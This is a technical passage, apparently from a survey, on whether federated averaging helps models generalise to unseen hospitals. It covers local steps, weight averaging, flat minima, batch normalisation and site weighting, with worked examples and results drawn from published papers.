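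Patel (2025), in *What Makes Local Updates Effective*, carries out this calculation for models with many weights. Site $k$ then has a matrix of second derivatives $H_k$ and its own optimum $w_k^*$. If all losses are quadratic and the sites count equally, pooled training ends at the average of the $w_k^*$ weighted by the matrices $H_k$. FedAvg with $s$ local steps of size $\eta$ replaces each $H_k$ in this average with

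$$C_k = I - (I - \eta H_k)^s.$$

In a direction where a site's curvature is $\lambda$, the site's optimum gets a weight of $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^s$ instead of $\lambda$. When $\eta s\lambda$ is small, this weight is roughly $\eta s\lambda$, so it is proportional to curvature, as in pooled training. When $\eta s\lambda$ is large, the weight is close to 1 and extra curvature increases it very little. In the two-site example, ten steps reduce the ratio of A's weight to B's from 9:1 to about 1.5:1.

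Patel interprets this as a form of regularisation. A site's loss may be extremely sharp in some direction because its model overfits or because someone has tampered with its data. In pooled training, such a site can pull the whole model towards its own optimum in that direction. Local steps limit this pull and favour directions on which the sites agree.

Patel says only that this "may lead to better generalization in practice", and does not test it on unseen domains. The derivation covers only quadratic losses, because the fixed point is hard even to write down for other losses. A loss can also be sharp for a good reason, such as a weight that matters for the diagnosis, and reducing the site's influence then does harm. The effect is separate from any search for flat minima, since a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere.

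The fixed point moves away from the pooled optimum only if the sites differ in both optimum and curvature. Patel bounds this distance by an expression proportional to the product of the two differences. If A and B had the same curvature, the fixed point would stay at the pooled optimum after any number of local steps, however far apart their optima were. In linear regression, the curvature is the covariance of the inputs, so the fixed point moves only if that covariance differs between sites, as it might with scanners of different contrast.

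Patel's main theorems show that several local steps can reach the pooled optimum in fewer rounds than one-step training when the sites have similar curvatures. Local steps also change the fixed point least when curvatures are similar, so a federation that reduces communication this way should end up with a model close to the pooled one, with similar performance on unseen domains.

### Learning features that the sites share

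A model with one weight can't show another possible benefit of local steps, which is that they help a model learn features useful at every site. Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *FedAvg with Fine Tuning*, prove that this happens in a simplified setting. At site $i$, an input $x$ consists of $d$ measurements, and the correct output is

$$y = \langle B_* v_i^*, x\rangle + \text{noise}.$$

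The $d \times k$ matrix $B_*$ is the same at every site. It reduces the $d$ measurements to $k$ useful features, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. The vector $v_i^*$, called the head, holds the weights that site $i$ gives to these features. FedAvg fits one matrix $B$ and one head $v$ for all sites. The aim is for $B$ to capture the same $k$ features as $B_*$, in any combination.

The theorem assumes that the sites are diverse enough for the heads $v_i^*$ to vary in all $k$ directions, which means that the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is above zero. This requires at least $k+1$ sites. The assumption would fail if every hospital gave the same weight to one of the features.

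The number of local steps matters because of how the heads enter the update of $B$. With a single step, every site starts from the same $B$ and $v$, and the server's average is

$$B_{\text{new}} = B(I - \eta vv^\top) + \eta B_*\bar v^* v^\top,$$

where $\bar v^*$ is the average of the sites' true heads. The differences between the heads have cancelled out, although they were the only evidence about most of the features. The update can improve $B$ in only one direction.

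With two steps, the first one gives site $i$ its own head:

$$v_i = (I - \eta B^\top B)v + \eta B^\top B_* v_i^*.$$

The second step adds $\eta B_* v_i^* v_i^\top$ to site $i$'s matrix. Since $v_i$ now depends on $v_i^*$, the differences between sites no longer cancel when the server averages these terms. If the heads vary in all $k$ directions, the average spans all $k$ directions too, and $B$ moves towards the true features in every direction. Most of the proof shows that $\eta B^\top B$ stays close to the identity matrix, which keeps the local heads about as diverse as the true ones.

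Under these conditions, and with a suitable start and a small enough step size, two or more local steps make $B$ converge to the true features exponentially fast in the number of rounds. Convergence is faster when the sites are more diverse. One local step does not guarantee convergence. For any start and any set of heads, Collins and colleagues construct a $B_*$ for which the error never falls below 70% of its initial value.

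The theorem assumes that each site can compute the exact gradient of its expected loss, as if it had unlimited data. It also assumes that inputs have the same distribution at every site, so the sites differ only in how outputs depend on inputs. The theorem therefore does not cover hospitals with different stains and scanners, because their input distributions differ.

In a simulation with 100 measurements, five shared features and 40 sites, FedAvg with two local steps learned the true features, but the one-step version did not. Only the one-step version converged to a point where the pooled loss has zero gradient. Even so, the two-step model had the lower error after 200 further training steps on a new site's data.

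Collins and colleagues then tested image networks. In one test, they trained on 80 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes, split among 80 sites with 500 images each, and created new sites from the other 20 classes. In another, they trained on CIFAR-100 and created new sites from CIFAR-10. They gave each new site ten passes of fine-tuning. In both tests, FedAvg with 50 local steps per round beat the one-step version, which ran for 50 times as many rounds so that both took the same total number of local steps.

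However, the one-step baseline may have been weak. In a related test on CIFAR-10, its features for two images of the same class were no more alike than those for images of different classes, whereas a well-trained pooled network would normally group images by class. Someone with pooled data and site labels could also use the sites' differences directly by fitting a separate head for each site on top of one shared matrix.

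A more basic limitation for domain generalisation is that Collins and colleagues measure the benefit after fine-tuning on labelled data from the new site, which is then no longer an unseen domain. In the linear setting, the benefit depends on this fine-tuning. Without it, the model must use one shared head everywhere. If new sites resemble the training sites, the best shared prediction uses the average head, which also minimises the pooled loss. Knowing all $k$ features helps only once the new site fits its own head, which takes on the order of $k$ labelled examples rather than $d$. The theorem therefore supports federated training for a new hospital that can label some of its own records, but not for one that wants to use the model without fine-tuning.

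### Alignment within sites and between them

Local training can also lose a benefit that pooled training has. Dandi, Barba and Jaggi (2021), in *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning*, start from the fact that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses small batches one after another. Take two batches $i$ and $j$ with gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ and second-derivative matrices $H_i$ and $H_j$, all at the starting point $w$. After a step on batch $i$, the gradient of batch $j$ is approximately $g_j - \eta H_j g_i$. The two steps together therefore lead to

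$$w - \eta(g_i + g_j) + \eta^2 H_j g_i.$$

In the opposite order, the last term is $\eta^2 H_i g_j$. If both orders are equally likely, the average of the last term is

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\bigl(H_j g_i + H_i g_j\bigr) = \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla\bigl(g_i^\top g_j\bigr).$$

SGD thus moves the weights a little towards regions where the two gradients have a larger inner product, so that a step that lowers the loss on one batch also lowers it on the other. For longer sequences, Dandi and colleagues show that SGD behaves approximately like full gradient descent on the average loss plus a small penalty of $\eta/4$ times the variance of the batch gradients.

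If each batch comes from a different hospital, this penalty favours weights that improve the model at several hospitals at once. Such weights seem more likely to rely on the tissue than on one hospital's stain, and so to work at a new hospital. Batches that mix cases from several hospitals have the same effect to a lesser degree. Part of the variance between these batches comes from how many cases each hospital happens to contribute, and this part shrinks as the batches grow.

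In each round of FedAvg, a site's local steps build only on that site's earlier steps, so the server's average contains inner products only between gradients of batches from the same site. Dandi and colleagues conclude that local steps align gradients within each site but not across sites.

The same expansion shows that local steps work against agreement between sites. Let each of $K$ equally weighted sites take two full-batch steps, and compare the averaged result with two steps on the pooled loss. To second order in the step size, the difference is

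$$w_{\text{FedAvg}} - w_{\text{pooled}} = \eta^2\,\nabla V(w), \qquad V(w) = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|g_k - \bar g\|^2,$$

where $g_k$ is now site $k$'s full gradient and $\bar g$ is the average over sites. FedAvg moves uphill on $V$, towards weights where the sites' gradients disagree more. In the two-site example, two pooled steps from the pooled optimum leave $w$ at 0.10, while two local steps and an averaging move it to 0.136, exactly as the formula predicts. Dandi and colleagues find a matching term when they compare FedAvg with SCAFFOLD, a method that corrects each local step by the difference between the site's gradient and the average one. For a small step size, the term grows roughly with the square of the number of local steps.

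They also built a method, FedGA, to restore alignment between sites. It starts each site's local training from a slightly shifted point, as if the other sites had just taken a step. They tested it on handwritten characters with 47 sites, in one case giving each site a single character and in the other shuffling the data among the sites:

| Method | One character per site | Shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
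| FedGA | 85.95% | 88.66% |
| SCAFFOLD | 84.67% | 88.56% |
| FedAvg | 82.90% | 88.32% |

FedGA beat FedAvg by about three points when the sites differed and by only 0.3 when they didn't, which fits the theory. But the test images showed the same 47 characters as the training data, so this is evidence about the participating sites' data, not about unseen domains. FedGA also needs an extra exchange with the server in each round, and the size of its shift is hard to tune.

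Two older algorithms, Reptile and Fish, differ in the same way. Reptile, which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman introduced in 2018, trains models to adapt quickly to new tasks. It takes several steps on one task, then moves the shared weights part of the way towards the result, which aligns gradients from different batches of the same task. If the tasks are hospitals and the server averages over several of them, this is essentially FedAvg. Fish, a method for domain generalisation on pooled data, takes one step on each domain in turn before it moves the shared weights, so it aligns gradients from different domains.

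Reptile is designed for models that will train further on the new task, and Fish for models that won't. This suggests how the results of Collins and colleagues and of Dandi and colleagues can both be right. Several steps at one site may produce weights that adapt well to a new site, while alternating between sites may produce weights that work better there without adaptation. A federation could imitate Fish by passing the model from hospital to hospital after every step, but a party with the pooled data can do the same without these transfers.

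### Very wide networks

All these differences may shrink in large enough networks. Jian and Liu (2025) prove in *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg* that the distance between local and averaged models falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. They also find that, in the limit of infinite width, FedAvg and centralised gradient descent produce the same weights after the same total number of steps. The two models then give the same output for any input, including inputs from unseen domains, so federation has no effect on domain generalisation in this limit.

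The reason is that a very wide network trained with suitably small steps barely moves from its initial weights. Its output then behaves like a linear function of the weights, so squared error becomes a quadratic loss. Sites with quadratic losses can still drift when they have no shared optimum, as A and B did. But a sufficiently wide network can fit every site's training data exactly with the same weights, so all the sites' losses can be zero at once.

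Showing that the two methods are equal at every stage of training requires a stronger assumption. Jian and Liu assume that the step size times the number of local steps is so small that its square is negligible. The second-order terms that make FedAvg differ from pooled training are of the same order as this square, so the assumption removes much of the difference in advance. The result also requires squared error and full-batch gradient descent. The features of such a network hardly change during training, so the kind of feature learning that Collins and colleagues describe cannot occur.

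In experiments with more ordinary settings, Jian and Liu trained networks of various widths across ten sites, with five local steps per round, and compared a very uneven split of the classes with an even one. On CIFAR-10, the uneven split lowered accuracy by 44.9 points for a narrow convolutional network but by only 2.4 points for one 32 times as wide. For residual networks, a common design with shortcut connections, the drop was 44.6 points at the smallest width and still 14.8 points at 16 times that width. Width clearly reduces the harm from drift, but these networks were not wide enough to eliminate it. The sites differed only in their mix of classes, so the experiments provide little evidence about hospitals whose images look different.

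### Do more varied sites make the model generalise better?

Some theoretical work suggests that differences between sites improve generalisation, but often in a narrower sense than domain generalisation. *Heterogeneity Matters even More in Distributed Learning* (Kavian, Chor and colleagues, 2025) studies a single round in which each site trains its own model and a server averages them. It defines generalisation error as the gap between error on the training data and error on new data from the same sites, so no unseen domain is involved.

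They derive an upper bound on this gap for support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. In the simplest case, two sites either draw their data from separate balls of radius $\rho$ or both draw from an equal mixture of the two balls. The test data is that mixture in both cases. The main term of the bound grows with $\rho^2$ when each site has its own ball, and with $(\rho + \text{distance between the centres})^2$ when both sites use the mixture. The bound is smaller for the more heterogeneous federation because a site with a narrower range of data has less room to overfit.

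Kavian and colleagues also measured the gap itself. In one experiment, two sites trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones, and the gap was smallest when one site had only the digits 0 to 3 and the other only 4 to 7.

A small gap doesn't mean a model is good, because a model that does equally badly on training and test data has no gap. Kavian and colleagues point out that heterogeneity can raise the training loss by more than it narrows the gap, and they don't claim that it lowers the test loss in general. Their result also depends on when training stops. When training ran for the same number of rounds at every level of heterogeneity, more varied sites had a smaller gap. When it continued until it reached a fixed training error, more varied sites needed more rounds and had a larger gap.

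The bounds by Wang and colleagues do cover unseen sites, provided these come from the same meta-distribution as the participants. They show that the out-of-sample gap and the participation gap both shrink at least as fast as one over the number of sites, for a single round of model averaging and a family of losses that includes squared error. The participation gap in the blood-marker example, $0.08/D$, falls at the same rate.

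A further bound by Wang and colleagues covers only the participating sites and points in the opposite direction from Kavian and colleagues' bound. It assumes a smooth, strongly convex loss and local models that fit their training data perfectly. The bound then contains a term that depends on how badly the averaged model fits each site's training data. This term is close to zero when the sites are alike and loosens the bound when they differ. Wang and colleagues explain that the argument doesn't easily extend to unseen sites, because it would require a model whose loss has zero gradient on any data a new site might hold.

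Neither paper compares FedAvg with pooled training on the same data, so neither shows that federation makes better use of varied sites.

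## How averaging weights can help on unseen domains

After the local steps, the server replaces the sites' models with their average. Averaging can improve performance on new data even when all the models were trained on the same data, but it can fail badly when the models are too different.

### Errors that cancel

Averaging weights resembles an older technique, the ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. If one model overestimates the chance that a patch contains tumour and another underestimates it, their errors partly cancel. An ensemble of 20 models takes 20 times as much computing for each prediction as the single model produced by averaging weights.

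Averaging models' weights gives nearly the same predictions as averaging their outputs if the weights are close together. This is because a network's output is almost a linear function of its weights over a small region, and for a linear function the two methods give the same result. The difference between them grows with the square of the distance between the models.

A model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, and output $uvx$ for input $x$ shows how this works. If the correct output is $x$, every pair with $uv=1$ is perfect. Averaging the perfect models $(1.25, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 1.25)$ gives $(1.025, 1.025)$, which outputs about $1.05x$, an error of 5%. Averaging $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$, which are a little over three times as far apart, gives an output of about $1.56x$, an error 11 times as large. Averaging $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ gives a model that outputs zero for every input.

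Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, work out what this means for an unseen domain $T$. For squared error and an average of $M$ models, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\left[\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\right] + O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

- The bias is the gap between the correct output and the average prediction over all possible training runs.
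- The variance measures how far a single run's predictions scatter around that average.
- The covariance measures how far two runs tend to err in the same direction.
- The locality term, $\bar\Delta^2$, is the expected squared distance between the averaged weights and the model furthest from them.

If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.4, the two middle terms come to 0.55 for four models and 0.43 for 20, and they never fall below 0.4. The same arithmetic applied to correlated hospitals, where adding more soon stopped helping.

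Averaging leaves the bias unchanged, so how much it helps depends on how the new domain differs from the old ones. If the inputs look different, as with an unfamiliar scanner, the training data constrains the predictions less and separate runs disagree more. Ramé and colleagues prove for very wide networks that the variance grows with the distance between training and test inputs, so averaging can remove more error. If the relation between inputs and labels changes, all the runs make the same mistake. This is why averaging failed on Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses at test time. Averaging is also unlikely to help much with the pneumonia shortcut that Compton and colleagues found, because models trained on the same hospitals would tend to learn the same shortcut.

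The formula assumes that all $M$ models come from the same random training procedure, but each site in a federation trains on different data. *Understanding and Improving Model Averaging in Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2023) derives a version for this case, which splits the bias into error on a site's own data and error due to differences between sites. The paper finds that, after the early rounds, most of the shared model's loss comes from the local models' errors on data unlike their own and from the largest distance between a local model and the average. Differences between sites therefore help by making the models' errors less alike, which lowers the covariance, but hurt by making each model worse on other sites' data and pushing the models apart.

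### Flat minima and shifted data

The other common explanation for why averaging helps concerns flat minima. With a fairly large step size, SGD keeps bouncing around the sides of a valley in the loss instead of settling at the bottom. The average of the points it visits lies nearer the middle of the valley.

Nitanda, Kikuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Why is parameter averaging beneficial in SGD?*, make this more precise. They treat SGD on a loss $f$ as approximately minimising a smoothed loss,

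$$F(v) = f(v) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\nabla^2 f(v)\,\Sigma\bigr) + O(\eta^3),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the gradient noise. The second term penalises curvature in the directions where the gradients are noisy. Under certain conditions on the smoothed loss, the average of SGD's steps gets closer to the minimum of $F$ than the individual steps do.

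Flatness might help on an unseen domain because the new domain's loss surface is a shifted version of the training surface. If the curvature is $\lambda$ and the minimum moves by $\delta$, a model at the old minimum has an extra loss of $\lambda\delta^2/2$. For a shift of 0.5, the extra loss is 1.125 with a curvature of 9 but only 0.125 with a curvature of 1. This comparison assumes the shift is the same size in both cases.

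Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, prove a bound that does not need this assumption. For $I$ training domains and a loss between 0 and 1, with high probability,

$$L_T(w) < \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\hat L(w+\Delta) + \frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(P_i,P_T) + \text{a sampling term}.$$

The first term is the highest training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the model, which is low in a flat region. The second measures how much the training domains differ from the new one, and Ramé and colleagues point out that flatness does not reduce it. If the new hospital's images are completely distinguishable from the training images, the divergence reaches its maximum of 2, the second term alone equals 1, and the bound is uninformative.

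Another objection is that sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled. In the two-weight model, $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ give the same output for every input, so they perform equally well on every unseen domain. But with the loss $\frac12(uv-1)^2$, the largest curvature at a minimum is $u^2+v^2$, which is 2 for the first model and about 100 for the second. Larger networks allow similar rescaling between layers. Dinh and colleagues disputed the link between flatness and generalisation in 2017, and researchers have since looked for measures of sharpness that rescaling doesn't change. Raw sharpness therefore cannot by itself explain generalisation, but methods that look for flat regions may still work.

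### Local SGD on a single distribution

Local SGD uses the same procedure as FedAvg, local steps followed by averaging, but runs on many processors in one data centre that all draw from the same data set. It therefore shows what local steps and averaging do when there are no differences between sites.

*Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD* (Lin, Patel and colleagues, 2018) proposes post-local SGD to fix a problem with large batches. When many processors share each training step, the combined batch becomes very large, and the model often does worse on test data even though it fits the training data equally well. Post-local SGD starts with ordinary SGD and switches to local steps when the step size first drops. On CIFAR-10 with 16 processors, ordinary SGD reached 92.5% test accuracy, and post-local SGD, with 16 local steps between averagings, reached about 93%. Using local steps from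 the start worked less well because taking many of them made the early part of training harder.

In 2021, Ortiz and colleagues questioned whether this advice holds on larger data sets. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they found that switching to local steps at the first drop in step size could reduce accuracy, while switching later improved it. They suggested that local steps help only briefly and that the switch should therefore come as late as possible.

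Gu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Why (and When) Does Local SGD Generalize Better Than SGD?*, offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. In their experiments, local SGD generalised better than ordinary SGD if the step size was small, training was long enough and the number of local steps suited the step size. The gain disappeared if either of the first two conditions was missing. An early switch to local SGD may happen while the step size is still too large, and a late one may leave too little training time. The gain that Ortiz and colleagues saw usually vanished at the next drop in step size, but Gu and colleagues could preserve it by increasing the number of local steps at that point.

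The theory covers the late phase of training, when the model is close to a connected set of minima and the average gradient is nearly zero. Gradient noise then makes the model drift slowly along this set, towards flatter regions. Taking more local steps strengthens the drift without increasing the random movement around it.

Local SGD's gains are modest. It added 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on ImageNet when training started from a partly trained model and used the step size that suited ordinary SGD best. The baseline also used large batches (4,096 images per step on CIFAR-10), whereas a hospital group with pooled data could use smaller ones. Most importantly, the training and test images came from the same distribution, so the experiments show that local steps and averaging can improve generalisation to new images from that distribution, but they don't test unseen domains.

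### Averaging on pooled data from several domains

The evidence on unseen domains comes from centralised training. Both Cha and colleagues and Ramé and colleagues used DomainBed, the test suite from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison. On each of five real-world image data sets, they trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out, which they did not use to choose settings.

SWAD averages the weights from a single training run. It adds the weights to the average after every step, starting when the validation loss first stops improving and ending when the loss has clearly begun to rise. Training continues from the latest weights, not from the average, whereas FedAvg restarts from the average in every round.

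SWAD averaged 66.9% over the five data sets, compared with 63.3% for the published ERM results. Part of this 3.6-point gain came from longer training, because Cha and colleagues tripled the number of steps on the largest data set. When they retrained ERM in their own setup, it scored 64.2%, which reduces the gain to 2.7 points. That is still much more than any specialised method gained in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison.

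Ramé and colleagues' method, DiWA, averages models from separate training runs. All the runs start from the same pretrained network but differ in their settings, batch order and image augmentation, so their errors should be less alike than those from successive steps of one run. These are their DomainBed results, with every method starting from the same kind of initial model:

| Method | Average accuracy on unseen domains |
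|---|---|
| ERM, best of 20 runs on validation data | 65.6% |
| Weights averaged within one run | 67.1% |
| Predictions averaged over 20 runs | 67.2% |
| DiWA, weights averaged over 20 runs | 67.6% |
| DiWA, weights averaged over 60 runs | 68.0% |

Most of the gain comes from averaging within a single run, which takes almost no extra computation. Averaging across separate runs raises accuracy by up to another 0.9 points but needs much more training, and it helps more in some domains than in others. On the artistic images in the OfficeHome data set, ERM scored 62.9%, averaging within one run scored 65.0%, and DiWA scored 67.3% with 20 runs. Averaging 60 models trained with three different objectives raised this to 69.1%, which supports the idea that averaging works better when the models are more varied.

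Tests of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) help to separate the two explanations, flatness and cancelling errors. SAM looks for flat minima directly. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. In Cha and colleagues' tests, mean accuracy was 64.5% with SAM alone, 66.9% with SWAD, which averages weights, and 65.5% with both. If flatness were the main reason averaging helps, SAM should have done about as well as SWAD, and combining them should have done no harm. Cha and colleagues suggest that SAM makes the weights along a run less varied, so there is less to gain from averaging them. Ramé and colleagues treat the same pattern as evidence against the flatness account. Cancelling errors seems the better explanation for unseen domains, although flatness may contribute.

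The choice of data sets favours averaging, because in all five the domains differ mainly in how the images look, and averaging should help most with that kind of shift.

### Flatness and averaging in federations

Caldarola, Caputo and Ciccone (2022) applied both ideas to federated training in *Improving Generalization in Federated Learning by Seeking Flat Minima*. The sites trained locally with SAM, or with ASAM, a variant that corrects for the scale of the weights. The server also applied stochastic weight averaging (SWA), keeping a running average of the shared model over the last quarter of the rounds. This averages the model over time, in addition to FedAvg's usual averaging over sites.

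In one experiment, CIFAR-100 was split among 100 sites, each with a single class, and five sites took part in each round. Accuracy was 30.3% with FedAvg, 36.0% with ASAM added, and 42.0% with both ASAM and SWA. In centralised training, adding ASAM and SWA raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.0%. The federated gain was about three times as large, but the improved federated model was still about ten points behind ordinary centralised training. Much of the gain therefore seems to be recovered accuracy that federated training had lost.

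Another experiment did test unseen domains. Models labelled every pixel in images of driving scenes from the IDDA data set, and the unseen domain was either the countryside or rain. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and correct regions, in percent. The sites had similar data in the "even" columns and dissimilar data in the "uneven" columns.

| Method | Countryside, even | Rain, even | Countryside, uneven | Rain, uneven |
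|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 48.6 | 27.4 | 36.0 | 24.6 |
| FedAvg with SAM | 49.7 | 30.0 | 37.8 | 29.3 |
| FedAvg with ASAM | 48.7 | 31.3 | 36.1 | 30.1 |
| FedAvg with SWA | 43.3 | 47.7 | 37.5 | 42.3 |
| FedAvg with ASAM and SWA | 44.2 | 51.8 | 39.7 | 45.4 |

SAM and ASAM raised the score slightly in the countryside and by three to six points in rain. SWA raised it by about 20 points in rain with even data, but lowered it by five points in the countryside, so a federation that tested SWA in only one of these domains would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The comparison had no baseline trained on pooled data, so it doesn't show whether these methods would have helped a central model as much.

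Later work casts doubt on using SAM at the sites when their data differ strongly. *Improving Generalization in Federated Learning with Highly Heterogeneous Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on a very uneven split of CIFAR-100, with 45.8% accuracy for FedAvg, 40.1% for FedAvg with SAM, and 50.3% for the paper's own method, FedSWA. FedSWA shrinks the step size during each round of local training, resets it at the next round, and has the server blend the new average with the previous shared model. The test images came from the same data set as the training images, so these results are not evidence about unseen domains.

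The problem is probably that a region can be flat for one site but steep for the federation as a whole. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *FedVSSAM*, call this flatness incompatibility. They measure how much each site's loss rises when its weights move a distance $\rho$ uphill, then take the variance of these rises across sites. Their upper bound on this variance grows with the differences between the sites' gradients, the noise in each site's batches and $\rho$. Noise matters because a move that raises the loss on one batch may lower it on the next, so that move is a poor guide to the site's loss surface. To address the incompatibility, they mix each site's gradient with a shared direction from the server, both when finding the uphill point and when updating the weights.

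A flat loss at every site does not guarantee a flat total loss, and pooled training can have the opposite problem. *DGSAM* (Song, Lee and Hwang, 2025) shows that SAM can find a point where the total loss is flat but an individual domain's loss is sharp. For example, if one domain's loss curves upwards with a curvature of 10 and another's curves downwards with a curvature of 8, their average has a curvature of only 1. DGSAM therefore reduces the sharpness of each domain's loss in turn.

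### Models too far apart to average

DiWA works only if the models start from the same pretrained weights and use fairly similar settings. When Ramé and colleagues gave the models different initial classifiers or extreme settings, the averaged model could perform worse than the individual models. FedAvg gives all sites the same starting weights in each round, but client drift can still move their models too far apart to average well.

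Caldarola and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-100. When the sites had similar data, a path of low error connected their local models, so averaging them made sense. When each site had a single class, the local models had high error on the full test set and lay in separate regions, and the averaged model performed poorly.

Averaging did not lead to a flat region in that case either. Each local model was at a flat minimum of its own loss, with a largest curvature of at most 14, because recognising a single class is easy. The averaged model's largest curvature on the overall loss was about 94. The argument that averaging finds the middle of a valley assumes that all the models are in the same valley, and models trained at very different sites may not be.

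### Batch normalisation across sites

Some networks have a further problem because they store statistics about their training data. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, rescales each internal feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, but for later predictions it uses running estimates stored with the model. Plain FedAvg averages these estimates along with the weights.

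Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 at one hospital and 10 at another because their scanners differ, with a variance of 1 at both. During local training, each hospital's normalisation layer centres the feature at 0. After averaging, the stored mean is 5 and the stored variance is 1, so the feature is centred at −5 for one hospital and +5 for the other, although the later layers were trained on values centred at 0. The variance of the pooled data would be 26, because it includes the difference between the hospitals' means, which the average of the two variances leaves out. Rescaling with the pooled variance would put the two centres at about −1 and +1.

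FedBN leaves the batch-normalisation layers out of the average, so each site keeps its own. SiloBN, which Caldarola and colleagues tested, keeps only the means and variances local and still averages the layers' learned scale and offset. On the uneven driving data, SiloBN raised the score in the rain experiment from 39.5 to 48.1 on the participating domains and from 24.6 to 39.7 in unseen rain, but in the unseen countryside the score fell from 36.0 to 32.8.

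Local statistics are a natural solution for participating hospitals, but the model stores none for a new hospital. The new hospital could compute them from its own unlabelled images, but that would be domain adaptation, and a fair comparison would adapt the pooled model in the same way.

### Pooled training with averaging as the baseline

Someone with the pooled data can average weights within a single training run, as SWAD does, across separate runs, as DiWA does, or across copies that each train on one hospital's data. Plain ERM is therefore too weak a baseline for deciding whether federation itself helps. In Ramé and colleagues' tests, averaging within a single pooled run added 1.5 points on unseen domains. If a federated model beats ERM by that much, averaging may explain the whole gain. To test whether federation adds anything beyond averaging, researchers need to compare the federated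 model with a pooled model that also uses weight averaging, and tune both in the same way.

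## How much each site counts in the average

When the server averages the sites' models, it has to decide how much each one counts. Standard FedAvg, as McMahan and colleagues defined it, weights each site by its number of cases. With other weights $p_k$ that add up to one, federated training aims at a different objective,

$$f_p(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k F_k(w),$$

which equals the pooled loss only when $p_k = n_k/n$. The model that minimises it may suit a new hospital better or worse than the pooled one.

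### Three hospitals of very different sizes

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 9,000, 900 and 100 cases. Their size weights are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, while equal weights are one third each. As in the two-site example, the model has a single weight $w$. The three losses all have a curvature of 1, and their optima are at 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Because the curvatures are equal, the best $w$ is the weighted average of the optima, which is $0.09\times1 + 0.01\times2 = 0.11$ with size weights and 1.00 with equal weights.

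The table gives the loss at unseen hospitals with the same curvature.

| Optimum of the unseen hospital | Size weights, $w=0.11$ | Equal weights, $w=1.00$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.076 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.396 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 1.786 | 0.500 |

Size weights give a lower loss at hospitals that resemble A, and equal weights give a lower loss at those with an optimum above 0.555. If a new hospital is 90% likely to resemble A, 9% likely to resemble B and 1% likely to resemble C, its expected loss is 0.06 with size weights and 0.46 with equal weights. If it is equally likely to resemble any of the three, its expected loss is 0.73 with size weights and 0.33 with equal weights. So size weights make sense if large hospitals are typical of the places that will use the model, and equal weights make sense if a hospital's size is a poor guide to how typical it is.

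Equal weights also make the result noisier, because C's 100 patients now get a third of the weight. In the blood-marker example, where the variance within each hospital was 1, the noise from sampling patients is $\sum_k p_k^2/n_k$. This is 0.00010 with size weights and 0.00125 with equal weights, about the same as for a simple average over 800 patients. With equal weights, 89% of the noise comes from C, which has 1% of the patients.

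The choice of hospitals also adds noise to the estimate. If the hospitals' means have a variance of 0.04, as in that example, the variance of the estimated overall mean is $\sum_k p_k^2(0.04 + 1/n_k)$, which is 0.033 with size weights and 0.015 with equal weights. Using A alone would give 0.040, so with size weights the other two hospitals reduce the variance only a little. Equal weights give the lower variance here unless the variance between hospitals is below about 0.0024. However, a neural network can overfit 100 cases badly, so C could do more harm to a real model than to this estimate.

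The solutions 0.11 and 1.00 assume that all hospitals take the same number of local steps. If each hospital instead makes one pass over its data in batches of 32, A takes about 281 steps, B 28 and C 3. With a step size of 0.01, A's copy of the model moves 94% of the way to its own optimum in a round, B's 25% and C's 3%. Training then settles at 0.03 with size weights and at 0.25 with equal weights. Even with equal weights, A has the most influence on the result because it takes the most steps.

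Any benefit from weighting sites equally requires departing from standard FedAvg, as the study of clinics in Tanzania and Rwanda did.

### Agnostic federated learning

In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) object to weighting sites by how much data they have, because a group's share of the training data may not match its share of the model's future use. In their example, a developer has plenty of data from expensive phones, where 70% of users are technical, and little from other phones, where only 5% are. If most future users have the other phones, the size-weighted model is fitted mainly to a minority of its users.

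They propose to prepare for the worst mixture of sites:

$$\min_w \max_{\lambda\in\Lambda} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k F_k(w).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a set of weights that add up to one, and $\Lambda$ is the set of mixtures to prepare for. If $\Lambda$ contains every mixture, the worst one puts all its weight on the site with the highest loss, so training minimises the highest loss at any site. In the three-hospital example, the agnostic solution is 1.00, the same as with equal weights. If B's optimum were 0 instead of 1, equal weights would give 0.67, but the agnostic solution would stay at 1.00, halfway between the lowest and highest site optima.

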